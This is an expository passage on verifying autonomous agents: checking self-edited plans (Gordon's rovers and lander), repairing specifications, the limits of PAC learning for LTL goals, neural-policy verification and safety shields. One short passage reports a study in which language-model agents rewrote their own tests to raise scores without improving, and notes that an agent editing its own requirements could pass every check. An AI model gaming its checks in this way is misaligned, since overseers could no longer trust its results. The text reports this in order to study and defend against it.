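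Liveness properties need the bound for another reason. When the model checker reports a cycle that the agent can repeat forever without reaching its goal, the tester can repeat it only finitely many times. If the agent has at most n states and goes through the cycle n + 1 times, it must have been in the same state twice at the same point of the cycle, so it can go on forever. Without a bound, the tester can't rule out that the agent would leave the cycle at the next repetition. Because a bound that is too low is dangerous and one that is too high makes the method inefficient, Pellen and colleagues restricted their study to safety properties, for which a violation on the real agent is conclusive without any bound.

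Combination locks are extreme cases. Peled and colleagues showed that in almost all randomly constructed automata, a moderate number of tests will reveal any fault. But this result offers little assurance if the designer gave the agent a special rule for a rare sequence of events.

### Proving the property for every remaining candidate

When the data leave several formulas or automata possible, the safe course is to prove the requirement for each of them. The first two traces at the crossing show what can happen otherwise. Here are three assumptions that fit both, and what each implies for two carts:

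| Assumption | Cart that enters on green | Cart that ignores the lamp |
|---|---|---|
| G ¬train | safe | safe |
| G (green → X ¬train) | may collide on the second half | may collide |
| G (green → X ¬train ∧ X X ¬train) | safe | may collide |

The first formula is the smallest, and it implies that a cart may ignore the lamp. The third gives the lamp's actual meaning. A designer who considers all three cannot yet prove that either cart is safe.

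The designer doesn't always need a separate proof for each candidate. If one assumption implies another, a proof from the weaker one covers both. In the table, the first implies the third and the third implies the second, so a proof from the second would have been enough. This proof fails for the cart that enters on green. The counterexample has a green lamp at some step and a train two steps later, for example at steps 1 and 3, and is a good trace to show the engineer. If the engineer rejects it, that rules out the second assumption and X X ¬train. Asking about failed proofs removes only candidates that matter for the requirement, and may settle the requirement before the lamp's exact rule is known.

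The candidate formulas also need a size limit. Without one, they include a formula that forbids exactly the rejected traces and allows everything else, including collisions that nobody has recorded. The limit has the same role as the bound on hidden states, and the strength of the proof depends on how well the chosen limit is justified.

Checking every candidate can take a long time. Roy and Huang's program generated up to 5.1 million formulas for targets of size 7. If all of them fitted the data and each check took a hundredth of a second, checking them one by one would take 14 hours, and the 31.4 million formulas of the larger run would take three and a half days. For a sealed agent, ruling out the other automata takes an exponential number of tests. Where a teacher is available, narrowing the candidates with labelled traces takes far less work. For targets of size 7 over unrestricted traces,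 about 21 labelled traces on average left only formulas with the same meaning, so a single proof covers them all.

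## Verifying an agent again after it has changed its own rules

A proof about an agent covers one particular set of rules, so if the agent changes a rule, the proof does not cover the new set. An agent in the field may not have time to repeat the whole check after every change. *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (Gordon, 2000) identifies which changes need no new check and shows how to shorten the check for the others. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not harm a human, which Gordon replaces with requirements that a program can test, such as "never delete a user's file".

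### Two rovers and a lander

Gordon's example has three agents on another planet. Rover F collects samples far away, rover I carries them back, and lander L sends data to Earth. Each agent's plan is a finite automaton:

| Agent | States | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| F | collecting, delivering | F-collect, F-deliver |
| I | receiving, delivering | I-receive, I-deliver |
| L | transmitting, pausing, receiving | L-transmit, L-pause, L-receive |

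At each step, every agent takes an action that its current state allows, observes what the others did, and follows the edge whose condition matches those actions. For example, if L is in its transmitting state and takes L-transmit while I takes I-receive, L moves to its receiving state. If I takes I-deliver instead, L stays in its transmitting state. A trace here is an infinite sequence of joint actions such as "F-collect, I-receive, L-transmit". The plans don't specify why an agent picks one allowed action over another, so a proof has to cover every choice.

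There are two requirements:

- P1: G ¬(I-deliver ∧ L-transmit)
- P2: G (F-deliver → *eventually* L-receive)

P1 is an invariant requiring that L never take in new data while it transmits old data. P2 is a response property requiring that every trigger (F-deliver) eventually lead to a response (L-receive). P2 uses the word "eventually" instead of the usual operator symbol F because F is the name of a rover here. A model checker confirmed both properties for the product of the three plans, which has at most 12 joint states. Gordon remarks that most readers could not have told that the properties hold by looking at the three automata.

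Once deployed, an agent adapts by making one small edit at a time. It can add or remove an edge, add or remove actions in an edge's condition, or move actions from one edge to another. For example, if rover I gets stuck at the lander, it can redirect the edge that leads back to "receiving" so that the rover stays in "delivering".

### Which edits preserve a proof

This table shows which edits keep a property that held before the edit, and which may break it.

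| Edit | Invariant, one plan | Response, one plan | Either, separate plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove an edge, or some of its actions | keeps | keeps | keeps |
| Move actions to an existing edge from the same state, or to a loop back to that state | keeps | may break | may break |
| Move actions to a new edge that leads to another state | may break | may break | may break |
| Add an edge, or add actions to one | may break | may break | may break |

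Removing behaviour preserves every property that held on all traces, because each trace of the smaller plan was already a trace of the larger one. This is true of P2 even when the deleted edge lies between a trigger and its response. If the agent can still go on forever some other way, it could already do so before the deletion, and the old proof covers that trace. If it cannot go on forever, there is no infinite trace to violate P2. The result therefore depends on excluding runs that get stuck. If a stopped run is instead treated as repeating its last state forever, a deletion could create a new trace on which the response never comes.

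For the same reason, an agent with no behaviour left satisfies every requirement. Gordon says that the learner must check that the edited plan still has at least one trace, but leaves an efficient way of checking this to future work. This check is weak on its own. If L's transmitter breaks and L deletes the action L-transmit, P1 and P2 still hold, although no data reaches Earth. If the designer had also proved that L transmits infinitely often, every old trace would have contained L-transmit, so the deletion would have left no traces and the check would have failed.

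Adding an edge or an action can create traces that the old proof did not cover. The simplest case is a new edge that leaves a reachable state and allows a forbidden action.

Moving actions between edges also creates new traces, but it can be safe for invariants. Suppose an action leads from state A to state B, and the agent redirects it to state C, to which A already has another edge. The agent could already take the action in A and could already reach C, so the edit changes the order in which actions can occur but makes no new action possible. A forbidden action therefore stays impossible. If there was no edge from A to C, C may have been unreachable, and the new edge may lead to a forbidden action there.

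Response properties depend on the order of actions. In one of Gordon's examples, every *a* must eventually be followed by a *d*. Before the edit, *a* takes the agent out of state 2 and towards a *d*. If the agent redirects *a* back to state 2, it can do *b* and then *a* forever, and *d* never occurs.

### Agents that learn separately

The results for moves assume a single plan, either one agent's own or a joint plan that all the agents follow. If each agent edits its own plan, a move that is safe for that plan may be unsafe for the product of the agents' plans.

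Gordon shows this with the lander. At the start, F is collecting, I is receiving and L is transmitting. If they take F-deliver, I-receive and L-transmit, F and I both move to "delivering" and L moves to "receiving". Suppose L redirects this edge so that L stays in "transmitting". L could already reach that state, so the edit adds nothing to what L can do by itself. But the three agents can now be in "delivering", "delivering" and "transmitting" at the same time. Agent I can then only deliver while L may transmit, which violates P1.

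The environment can take the role of the other agent. Suppose the cart at the crossing changes its rule for the first half of the rails from "continue" to "stay". All its positions were reachable before, but the combination "on the first half, with a train" was not. It becomes reachable because the cart is still there when the lamp's guarantee runs out after two steps. A move between edges is therefore guaranteed to preserve invariants about the cart's own actions, such as "never reverse", but not the no-collision requirement.

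Only removals remain safe when agents learn separately. They are safe for every property, and confirming this does not require rebuilding the product.

### Rechecking only what an edit can affect

For the other edits, Gordon shortens the check. Her algorithms assume that the property held before the edit and that the results of the previous check are still in memory.

The first saving comes from rebuilding only part of the product. With three agents of 45 states each and 12 joint actions, the transition table has 45³ × 12 entries, or about 1.1 million. If one agent changes where one joint action leads from one of its states, only the 45² = 2,025 entries that combine this state and action can change.

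The search can also restart at the edit. It begins at the previously reached joint states that contain the edited state, follows only the changed action from them, and then explores everything after that. It does not need to recheck the part of a trace before the edit. In the worst case, almost everything comes after the edit, and the search takes as long as a full one.

If the agent has only added actions to an existing edge of a single plan, no search is necessary. For an invariant, it is enough to check that none of the new actions is forbidden, or that the edge starts at an unreachable state. For a response property, the test has two conditions:

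1. No new action is a trigger.
2. If every old action on the edge was a response, every new one is too.

This is enough because we can turn any trace of the edited plan into a trace of the old plan by replacing each new action with an old one from the same edge, choosing one that isn't a response if possible. Each trigger in the resulting trace gets a response, because it is a trace of the old plan. The replacement removes no triggers, since new actions are never triggers, and it puts a response only where the new action was already one. So each trigger in the edited plan's trace gets a response too.

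All these methods are sound: if they report that a property holds, it does. They are also complete for invariants, so any failure they report is real. For response properties, they can report a failure even though the property holds. For example, if every old action on an edge was a response, the two-part test rejects a new action there that isn't one, even if a response always follows later.

Gordon timed the methods on randomly generated plans, with five properties of each kind and six runs per property. These are the average times for three agents with 45 states each:

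| Edit and method | Property | Full check | Shortened check | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redirect one action; restart at the edit | invariant | 0.40 s | 0.002 s | about 230 |
| Redirect one action; restart at the edit | response | 0.77 s | 0.09 s | about 8 |
| Add an action to an edge; look only at new actions | invariant | 0.21 s | 0.000002 s | about 100,000 |
| Add an action to an edge; two-part test | response | 2,871 s | 0.000006 s | about 480 million |

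The paper's claim of a half-billion-fold speedup comes from the last row. With 25 states per agent, the speedup is about 14-million-fold.

Much of this speedup comes from a slow baseline. The full check took 48 minutes because it looked for every violation and found 12,553 per run on average. Unlike the nested search described earlier, it also cleared its marks before each inner search, so it searched the same states repeatedly. In the tests with redirected actions, which produced no violations, a full check of plans of the same size took 0.77 seconds. The two-part test is about 130,000 times faster than that.

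The test plans were also unlike those a designer would want at the start of a mission. Gordon made sure that the response properties held initially by generating plans in which the trigger could never occur, so the properties were vacuously true before the edit.

The two-part test also raised many false alarms. At the larger size it flagged 73% of the edits, including 50% of all edits that it flagged wrongly, so about two in three of its warnings were false. Gordon replies that an agent can try a long series of edits in less time than one full check takes. The agent can also run the full check whenever the two-part test fails, which removes the false alarms and still saves time when the test succeeds.

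Some such compromise is unavoidable for agents that are arbitrary programs. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no procedure that always finishes can both reject every change that isn't an improvement and never miss an available improvement. This result doesn't apply to Gordon's plans because they are finite, so a full search can answer each question.

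### Rules and neural networks

When an agent follows a list of rules, editing one rule rarely changes just one edge. Gordon chose automata over rule sets partly because rules interact in ways that make them hard to verify. Even deleting a rule may not remove behaviour. Suppose the cart deletes "if waiting and the lamp is green, enter". Its last rule, "otherwise, wait", now applies at a green lamp, so the cart can wait forever and the arrival proof fails. If it instead deletes the higher-priority rule "if waiting and the flag is up, wait", it may enter against the keeper's flag. In Gordon's terms, both edits move a condition from one edge to another in every state where the deleted rule used to apply. Because the text of the rules can be misleading, one has to compare the traces before and after an edit to tell whether it is safe.

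*VEPA* (2026) checks the rule set itself for conflicts. The rules allow or block the actions of an agent built on a language model, and they change as the agent meets new cases. A verifier rejects any update that would make two rules with opposite decisions apply to the same event. If the first rule set has no conflicts, no later one does. Removing rules cannot create a conflict, although it can leave an event without any rule. The check does not cover sequences of events, so a requirement such as P2 would need a separate proof.

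A neural network has no edges or rules to edit, and one training step can change all its parameters. *SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) starts with a network that is safe on one task. Before the network trains on a new task, the method computes a range for each parameter, such that any network whose parameters are all within their ranges is also safe on the first task. After each training step, it moves any parameter that has left its range back to the nearest limit, so no new check is necessary, as with Gordon's removals.

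The calculation uses the probabilities that the network assigns to its actions. If the k safe actions in a state have a total probability above k/(k+1), at least one of them has a probability above 1/(k+1). The unsafe actions have a total probability below 1/(k+1), so the most probable action is safe. Interval arithmetic gives a lower bound on the safe actions' total probability that holds for every network within the ranges.

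In one test, a network learned to cross a four-by-four grid without falling into holes, then trained on a grid with the holes in different places. The table gives averages over ten repetitions. The "penalty" method discourages changes to important parameters but does not forbid them.

| Training on the new grid | Dangerous states handled safely, old grid | Runs without a fall, old grid | Success, new grid |
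|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 88% | 10% | 100% |
| With a penalty | 94% | 60% | 100% |
| Within the safe ranges | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The guarantee covers only the old grid. On the new grid, the network learned to avoid holes from rewards alone, so its safety there is unproven. The safe ranges may not contain a network that does the new task well, and on an eight-by-eight grid, success on the new task fell slightly. The method requires a complete list of the dangerous states and an agent that always takes its most probable action.

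Reusing results from earlier checks has saved less time with neural networks than it did in Gordon's tests. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes a method that stores combinations of neuron states that an earlier search ruled out. It reports speedups of up to 1.9 times on a series of related questions about one unchanged network.

### After a failed check

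If an edit fails its check, the agent can return to the old plan and try a different edit, or keep the edit and repair the plan elsewhere. Repair needs a method that reports all real violations and no false ones, which rules out the two-part test. Gordon suggests using counterexamples to guide repair but leaves repair to future work. *CaMeLoT* (2026) uses counterexamples to guide the repair of plans written by a language model. It translates the plan into a finite automaton and model-checks the automaton before any step runs. If the plan carries out an isolation step without the approval that a policy requires, the planner can use the counterexample to insert a request for approval.

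An agent can return to its old plan only if it has kept a copy. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) considers the case where a verifier wrongly accepts a bad change and the mistake is discovered later. With a stored copy, the system can undo the change by overwriting it. Without one, for example after retraining a model in place, the system has to construct the undo as a new change, which must pass the same verifier that accepted the bad one.

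Sometimes the agent's task changes during a run. Suppose a robot has to visit room 1 and then room 2, and after it has visited room 1, someone asks it to also visit room 3. Planning for both goals from scratch would send it back to room 1. *Incremental LTLf Synthesis* (De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by storing an automaton for each goal and updating its current state at every step. When a new goal arrives, the program builds an automaton for that goal only, combines it with the stored ones and computes a new strategy. This strategy satisfies the old goal, counted from the start of the run, and the new goal, counted from the time it arrived.

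In the worst case, this takes as long as ordinary synthesis, whose running time is doubly exponential in the length of the goals. Storing the automata still helps in practice. In a test where an agent had to keep a plant alive for longer and longer, the program added all 30 goals within an hour, at about 9 seconds each. A version that rebuilt every automaton added 19, at 155 seconds each. On a test with a nine-bit counter, neither version added any goals. If old and new goals conflict, the program reports that no strategy exists, but someone else has to decide which goal to give up.

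### When the world changes instead of the agent

Gordon's method rechecks an agent's plan only after the plan is edited. If the lamp at the crossing starts to behave differently, the cart's plan stays the same, so the method doesn't recheck it, even though the old proof assumes the lamp's earlier behavior. A later edit makes this worse, because the shortened check that follows it assumes the old proof still holds.

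An agent can notice some changes by comparing what its actions do with what they should do. *Adaptive Cognitive Agents* (Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues) gives an agent explicit descriptions of the expected effects of its actions, and the agent updates these descriptions and its plans when an action stops working as expected. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes making this kind of checking part of verification. The agent would keep estimating how accurate its model of the world is, and the verifier would withhold approval where the model is unreliable. In one example, a warehouse robot discovers a shortcut that it has rarely used, and its model predicts that the route is safe only because the robot has never seen the forklifts there. The paper is a research agenda, and Delgrange says that existing methods either need an accurate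 model from the start or don't scale to large environments.

Once an environment assumption has failed, the specification itself needs repair. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this for GR(1), a restricted form of LTL that allows faster synthesis. It first weakens the assumptions to allow what has happened, then tests whether an agent can still meet all its requirements. If not, it weakens the requirements too, as little as possible, and synthesizes again. In its example, a mine pump could no longer meet both its requirement about high water and its requirement about methane. Since running the pump near methane is dangerous, the repair kept the methane requirement and changed the other to

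G (highwater ∧ ¬methane → X pump)

The mine may now flood while there is methane. Accepting this requires a judgement about which danger is worse, which cannot be derived from the logic alone. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) points out that a specification can always be repaired trivially by replacing all its assumptions and requirements with *true*. That repair allows every behaviour of the agent, so a repair method also has to preserve as much of the original specification as it can.

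An agent that may edit its own requirements could pass every check in this way. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026) tested a weaker form of this problem, with language models that rewrote both their policy and the tests for it. The agents could improve their results on their own tests without improving the policy, and weaker agents often overwrote useful strategies while keeping easy tests. The study's remedy was to let a procedure outside the agent's control decide which changes to accept. Under this remedy, Gordon's rovers would be allowed to edit their plans but not P1 or P2.

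## Verifying policies learned by trial and error

Gordon's rovers start with plans that people wrote, but many agents instead act on a policy that a training program found by trial and error. A policy is a mapping from states or histories to actions. These learned policies are usually neural networks, which have no list of rules to translate into formulas.

The standard setting for such training is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a finite set of states, with one initial state; a set of actions; and transition probabilities, where P(s, a, s′) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. Unlike a transition system, which specifies only which steps are possible, an MDP also specifies how likely they are. Under a given policy, a run therefore satisfies each LTL formula with some probability.

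In reinforcement learning, the training program has no access to the transition probabilities. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) instead gives it a simulator with two functions. One returns the environment to its initial state, and the other carries out an action and returns a next state drawn at random. Each step also yields a numerical reward, and the program looks for the policy with the highest expected total. Later rewards usually count for less, because the program multiplies a reward that comes t steps later by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1.

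### Turning a temporal goal into a reward

A reward depends on the latest step, but an LTL goal concerns the whole trace. For example, a robot's current position doesn't show whether it visited room 1 before room 2. The usual remedy is to run an automaton for the formula alongside the MDP, as in model checking, but here the automaton accepts the traces that satisfy the formula. The policy takes the automaton's state as an input, and any nondeterministic choices in the automaton become extra actions for the policy. The agent receives a reward whenever the automaton is in an accepting state.

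Even a policy that maximizes this reward may not maximize the probability of satisfying the formula. Suppose the cart has two ways to satisfy F across. It can wait for the lamp, which turns green with probability 0.001 at each step, and then get across at once. Or it can take a side track, which gets it across at the next step with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves it stuck forever. Waiting satisfies the formula with probability 1. But with a reward of 1 for arriving and γ = 0.99, the expected discounted reward is about 0.09 for waiting and 0.89 for the side track, so training favours the side track. Waiting has the higher value only if γ is above about 0.99989. If the lamp turned green a tenth as often, γ would have to be ten times closer to 1.

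Alur and colleagues proved that for a goal such as F across, no discounted reward fixed in advance, even one that depends on the history, works for all transition probabilities. Some translations of goals into rewards are guaranteed to work, but only for discount factors close enough to 1, and how close depends on the unknown probabilities.

Such training can still produce useful behaviour. A robot moving at random almost never completes a long task, so it almost never gets a reward. *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) addresses this problem. From each automaton state, the method extracts the subgoals that lead onward and the condition that must hold to keep the task from failing permanently. It also relabels unsuccessful attempts as successes at reaching whatever the robot did reach. A second network learns to predict whether an action will ever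 lead to a safety violation, and the policy chooses only among actions this network classifies as safe. The researchers deployed the policy on a six-jointed robot arm that had to reach goals in a cluttered, cabinet-like space. However, the safety network is also learned and can be wrong, and no part of the procedure examines all the traces the finished policy can produce.

### What a thousand safe steps show

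Suppose that a trained agent runs for 1,000 steps without a failure, and the requirement is G ¬failure. Two very different environments would make this run almost equally likely:

| Chance of failure per step | Probability of 1,000 safe steps | Probability of G ¬failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| one in a million | 0.999 | 0 |

The last entry is 0 because the chance of n safe steps, (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ, shrinks towards 0 as n grows. The agent will eventually fail with probability 1, though probably not soon.

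If each step has an independent risk r of failure, the chance of 1,000 safe steps is (1 − r)¹⁰⁰⁰. This is below 5% if r is more than about 0.3%, so after observing 1,000 safe steps, we can conclude with 95% confidence that r is at most about 0.3%. But at 0.3% per step, the chance of a failure within 100 steps is still about 26%.

Alur and colleagues say such goals are not robust, because an arbitrarily small error in an estimated probability can make the worst policy look like the best. Discounted rewards don't have this weakness, since steps in the distant future hardly affect the total.

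Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) formalize this difficulty as a theorem in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*. The theorem concerns a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee, which requires that, for every finite MDP and any ε and δ, the training program return, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose chance of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. The number of samples may grow polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions, but it must not depend on the transition probabilities.

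Yang and colleagues proved that this is possible if and only if the formula is *finitary*, meaning that for some fixed n, the first n steps of any trace determine whether the trace satisfies the formula. The formula X across is finitary, but F across, G ¬failure and G F green are not.

The proof uses two MDPs that are hard to tell apart. In the first, action a₁ leads from the start to a goal with probability p, and action a₂ leads to a trap with probability p. Otherwise, either action leaves the agent at the start. The second MDP swaps the two actions. For the formula F goal, the best policy in each MDP succeeds with probability 1. But any policy's success probabilities in the two MDPs add up to 1, so no policy can do well in both.

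Until the program has seen a step that leaves the start, its data are equally likely in both MDPs. The chance of seeing no such step in N samples is at least (1 − p)ᴺ, which leads to the lower bound

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

For δ = 0.1, this is about 1,600 samples if p is one in a thousand and 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Since p can be arbitrarily small, no fixed N is enough.

The theorem holds even for a program that can choose any state and action to sample, and for policies that depend on the whole history. Yang and colleagues extend it to other formulas by using traces that satisfy the formula but could start violating it at any time, such as the trace of an agent that has been safe so far, or traces that violate the formula but could start satisfying it at any time. They also ran several published training algorithms on the two MDPs, with p between 0.1 and 0.001 and up to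 100,000 samples. The algorithms needed more samples to find a near-optimal policy 90% of the time when p was smaller.

Alur and colleagues independently proved a similar result for safety goals, and noted that their proof also works for goals of the form "eventually reach this state". In their version, the algorithm outputs a new policy after every step and never has to stop. No algorithm can ensure with high probability that all but N of these policies are near-optimal, even if N can be any function of the required accuracy and confidence and of the size of the MDP and the formula.

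### Deadlines and extra knowledge

A deadline restores the guarantee because it makes the formula finitary. If the requirement is only that no failure happens in the next 100 steps, about 30,000 safe steps are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the risk is at most 1%, again assuming independent steps. Yang and colleagues convert any finitary formula into a reward over a fixed number of steps, for which suitable training algorithms already existed.

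Another option is to use a known lower bound on the environment's transition probabilities. Suppose the designer knows that every possible step has a probability of at least 1%. Then the risk of failure per step is either 0 or at least 1%. If it were 1%, the chance of 1,000 safe steps in a row would be only about 1 in 23,000. A designer who has seen such a run can be very confident that the risk is 0, in which case G ¬failure holds with probability 1. In a larger MDP, the program has to try every relevant action in every relevant state often enough for this argument to apply.

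Knowing how quickly a process converges can also help. Yang and colleagues cite an algorithm whose guarantee depends on how long the MDP takes to reach a steady state. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) instead uses the "ε-recurrence time", which measures how fast a policy converges to satisfying the goal. All these numbers are assumptions about the environment that the data can't confirm. For example, a learner can't tell from a thousand safe steps whether the smallest probability is 1% or one in a million.

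A designer without such knowledge can weaken the goal. Delgrange recommends a discounted temporal logic, which keeps much of LTL's expressiveness but comes with PAC guarantees. The designer can also accept whatever accuracy the program reaches in the available time. Yang and colleagues point out that the reported ε may then be 1, a bound that any policy satisfies.

### Checking the finished network

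The impossibility results concern learning in an unknown environment, but a designer can also examine the network after training, when it no longer changes. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) finds that the most mature tools check one decision at a time. The user specifies a set of inputs and a set of unsafe outputs. In one example, a robot has an obstacle directly ahead and can go forward, left or right. The network scores each action, and the robot takes the one with the highest score. The requirement is that "forward" never has the highest score for any sensor readings within a certain distance of the expected ones.

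One method encodes the network as logical constraints and searches for an input that violates the requirement. The search either finds a counterexample or proves that there is none, but the problem is NP-hard. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes falsification, by contrast, as a search for counterexamples that gives no guarantee if it finds none.

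A faster method computes bounds on the scores. Suppose that over the whole input region, "forward" scores between 0.2 and 0.6, and "left" between 0.5 and 0.9. These ranges overlap, so they don't show whether the robot ever goes forward. The program therefore splits the region in two. If "forward" scores at most 0.4 and "left" at least 0.5 in one half, and "forward" scores at most 0.6 and "left" at least 0.7 in the other, then "left" always scores higher and the robot never goes forward. In the worst case, the number of splits grows exponentially. Still, Marzari and colleagues found that methods based on bounds consistently outperformed exact solvers on networks trained for tasks such as balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft.

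An inductive proof can extend checks of single decisions to a whole run. Suppose a check shows that the cart's network never sends the cart onto the crossing on red and always keeps it moving once it is there. The proof of no collision uses no other facts about the cart's choices on the way across, so it applies to the network too. The check must cover every input that the sensors can produce in these situations.

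Without such an argument, the designer has to check many steps ahead, which requires a model of the environment. The program computes all states that the policy could reach in one step, then all that it could reach from those, and so on. To save time, it replaces each set with a slightly larger one that is easier to describe. The excess grows with each step, and the set may eventually include collisions that cannot happen.

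Some methods avoid this with a certificate. For systems with continuous motion, a barrier function serves the same purpose as an inductive invariant, and a Lyapunov function is similar to a ranking function. If the certificate is itself a trained network, that network also needs to be verified. Marzari and colleagues note that methods that look many steps ahead have no standard benchmarks, which makes their speeds hard to compare.

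Probabilistic methods give up certainty for speed. Some bound the chance of an unsafe action within a region of inputs, and others sample whole runs. Sampling can bound the risk over a fixed number of steps, but without extra knowledge it cannot show that G ¬failure has probability 1, because a run that is safe for a thousand steps can still fail later.

Other tools describe all the inputs for which the network chooses an unsafe action. The designer can then retrain the network on them or block them. The survey compares an exact method with faster ones, on an aircraft collision-avoidance network (VCAS) and one that steers an aircraft into formation (Dubins rejoin):

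| Task | Method | Share of unsafe region found | Error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | exact | 100% | 0% | 6,352 s |
| VCAS | PREMAP | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 s |
| VCAS | RF-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |
| Dubins rejoin | PREMAP | 78.7% | 0% | 656 s |
| Dubins rejoin | RF-ProVe | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 s |

The fast methods are useful for finding weak spots, but they miss roughly 10% to 20% of the unsafe region here, so an input they do not list may still be unsafe.

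Another approach is to extract a simpler policy from the network and verify that. This matters most for recurrent networks, which carry a memory from step to step and so can respond to the same observation with different actions. Marzari and colleagues describe work that divides the possible memory contents into finitely many groups. This gives a finite automaton, which a model checker can combine with a model of the environment. The number of groups can grow exponentially with the size of the memory. The proof is about the automaton, so it applies to the network only if the two act alike, as with automata learned from a sealed agent. The designer can avoid this condition by deploying the automaton instead of the network.

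### Shields

A shield avoids the need to verify the network. It is a program that determines which actions are acceptable in each state and replaces any other action the policy chooses. If its model of the environment is right, its safety guarantee holds for every policy, including one still in training.

It isn't enough to block actions that cause a violation at the next step. Suppose the invented cart has a learned policy that chooses between "go" (move on by one position) and "stay" at each step. Let c again be the number of promised train-free steps that remain, which is 2 whenever the lamp is green. Working backwards from possible collisions gives this shield:

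| Cart | c | Allowed actions |
|---|---|---|
| waiting | 2 | go, stay |
| waiting | 0 or 1 | stay |
| first half | 2 | go, stay |
| first half | 1 | go |
| second half | 1 or 2 | go, stay |
| second half | 0 | go |

If the cart stays on the first half when c is 1, it will not collide at the next step. But it will then need at least one more step on the rails, and the lamp's signal does not guarantee that this step is safe. The shield therefore has to intervene before the danger is immediate. The shield does not ensure that the cart arrives, since a waiting cart is always allowed to stay.

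*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that automatically generates the model and shield for small grid worlds. In one test, an agent had to reach a goal while an adversary tried to catch it. The shield allowed no risk, even if the adversary made the moves most dangerous to the agent. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and consistently avoided the adversary.

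### Shields that learn the probabilities

In many environments no policy is perfectly safe, so a shield has to allow some risk. Computing such a shield requires the transition probabilities, which are usually unknown. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) assume that the designer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. Their program estimates the probabilities during training and recomputes the shield every 1,000 episodes.

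By default, the shield allows an action if the agent can then remain safe for the next 100 steps with an estimated probability of at least 95%. If no action meets this threshold, the shield allows the safest action and any others within one percentage point of it. It does not account for risks already taken, so a series of allowed actions can carry a total risk of more than 5%.

The estimates are intervals, so the designer has to choose how to use them. Suppose the limit on risk is 20% and an action's estimated risk is between 10% and 30%. A cautious shield blocks the action, while an optimistic one allows it. A cautious shield can also prevent the agent from collecting the data that would show an action to be safe. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the shield on 5% of training steps and pick any action at random, so violations remain possible during training.

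They tested the method in five simulated environments with 202 to 2,000 states, repeating each run 100 times. The number of steps the shield looked ahead made a large difference in two of the environments. In "crossroads", the agent chooses between two roads and follows its choice for 100 steps. One road is safe, and the other gives higher rewards but is risky. In "gravity", the agent tries to collect rewards at checkpoints near a gravity well without crashing into it. Each percentage is the chance that the final policy produces an unsafe episode.

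| Steps ahead | Crossroads: reward | Unsafe | Gravity: reward | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 75 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 13.55 | 6.9% |
| 100 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 1.24 | 1.5% |

A shield that looked 75 steps ahead still let the agent take a risky route. In an environment where an aircraft has to avoid another plane, about 8% of episodes were unsafe, and looking further ahead didn't help. Brorholt and colleagues explain that the agent finds an imperfect route early and then collects most of its data there. This makes the route look safer than less explored ones, so a cautious shield keeps the agent on it even when a safer one exists.

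### Shields built on a false assumption

Better estimates don't help if the shield's model rules out something that can happen. The mine pump's original specification assumed that high water and methane never occur together. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* measures what happens when a shield relies on this assumption and the assumption fails in deployment. The table gives averages over ten training runs of 200,000 steps for the networks. Success means meeting the repaired requirements, and rewards closer to zero are better.

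| Controller | Success in training | Success in deployment | Reward in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network without a shield | 0% | 0% | −672 |
| Network with a fixed shield | 100% | 0% | −747 |
| Network with a self-repairing shield | 100% | 100% | −765 |
| Fixed controller built from the repaired specification | 100% | 100% | −1,018 |

The fixed shield worked perfectly as long as its assumption held, so its training record contained no sign that it could fail otherwise. The self-repairing shield reduced reward only slightly by comparison. The fixed controller was just as compliant, but it could not learn at what times pumping is cheap.

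The paper also adds the requirement that high water must always clear eventually. This is impossible to guarantee without a further assumption, because the pump cannot run while methane is present, and methane could be present forever. The assumption G F (¬methane ∧ X ¬methane) is enough, since it guarantees that two consecutive methane-free steps occur infinitely often.

The second experiment used the video game Seaquest, in which a submarine must not run out of oxygen. During training, oxygen fell by one unit per step under water. In the test, it fell twice as fast below a certain level. Fixed shields based on the slower rate failed in almost every test episode. The self-repairing shield kept the submarine supplied with oxygen in every episode. Its average reward was 59, compared with 76 for a shield that had the right oxygen model from the start. Two training methods that treat safety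 as a constraint and use no shield were also always safe, but scored only 20 and 22.

The program starts the repair only after the environment has broken an assumption, and it pauses the agent while it computes a new shield. A pump can safely be paused, unlike a cart on the rails. If the lamp stops behaving as assumed while the cart is crossing, the program may not detect the violation until a train hits the cart.

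## Checking the behaviour of learning agents from their traces

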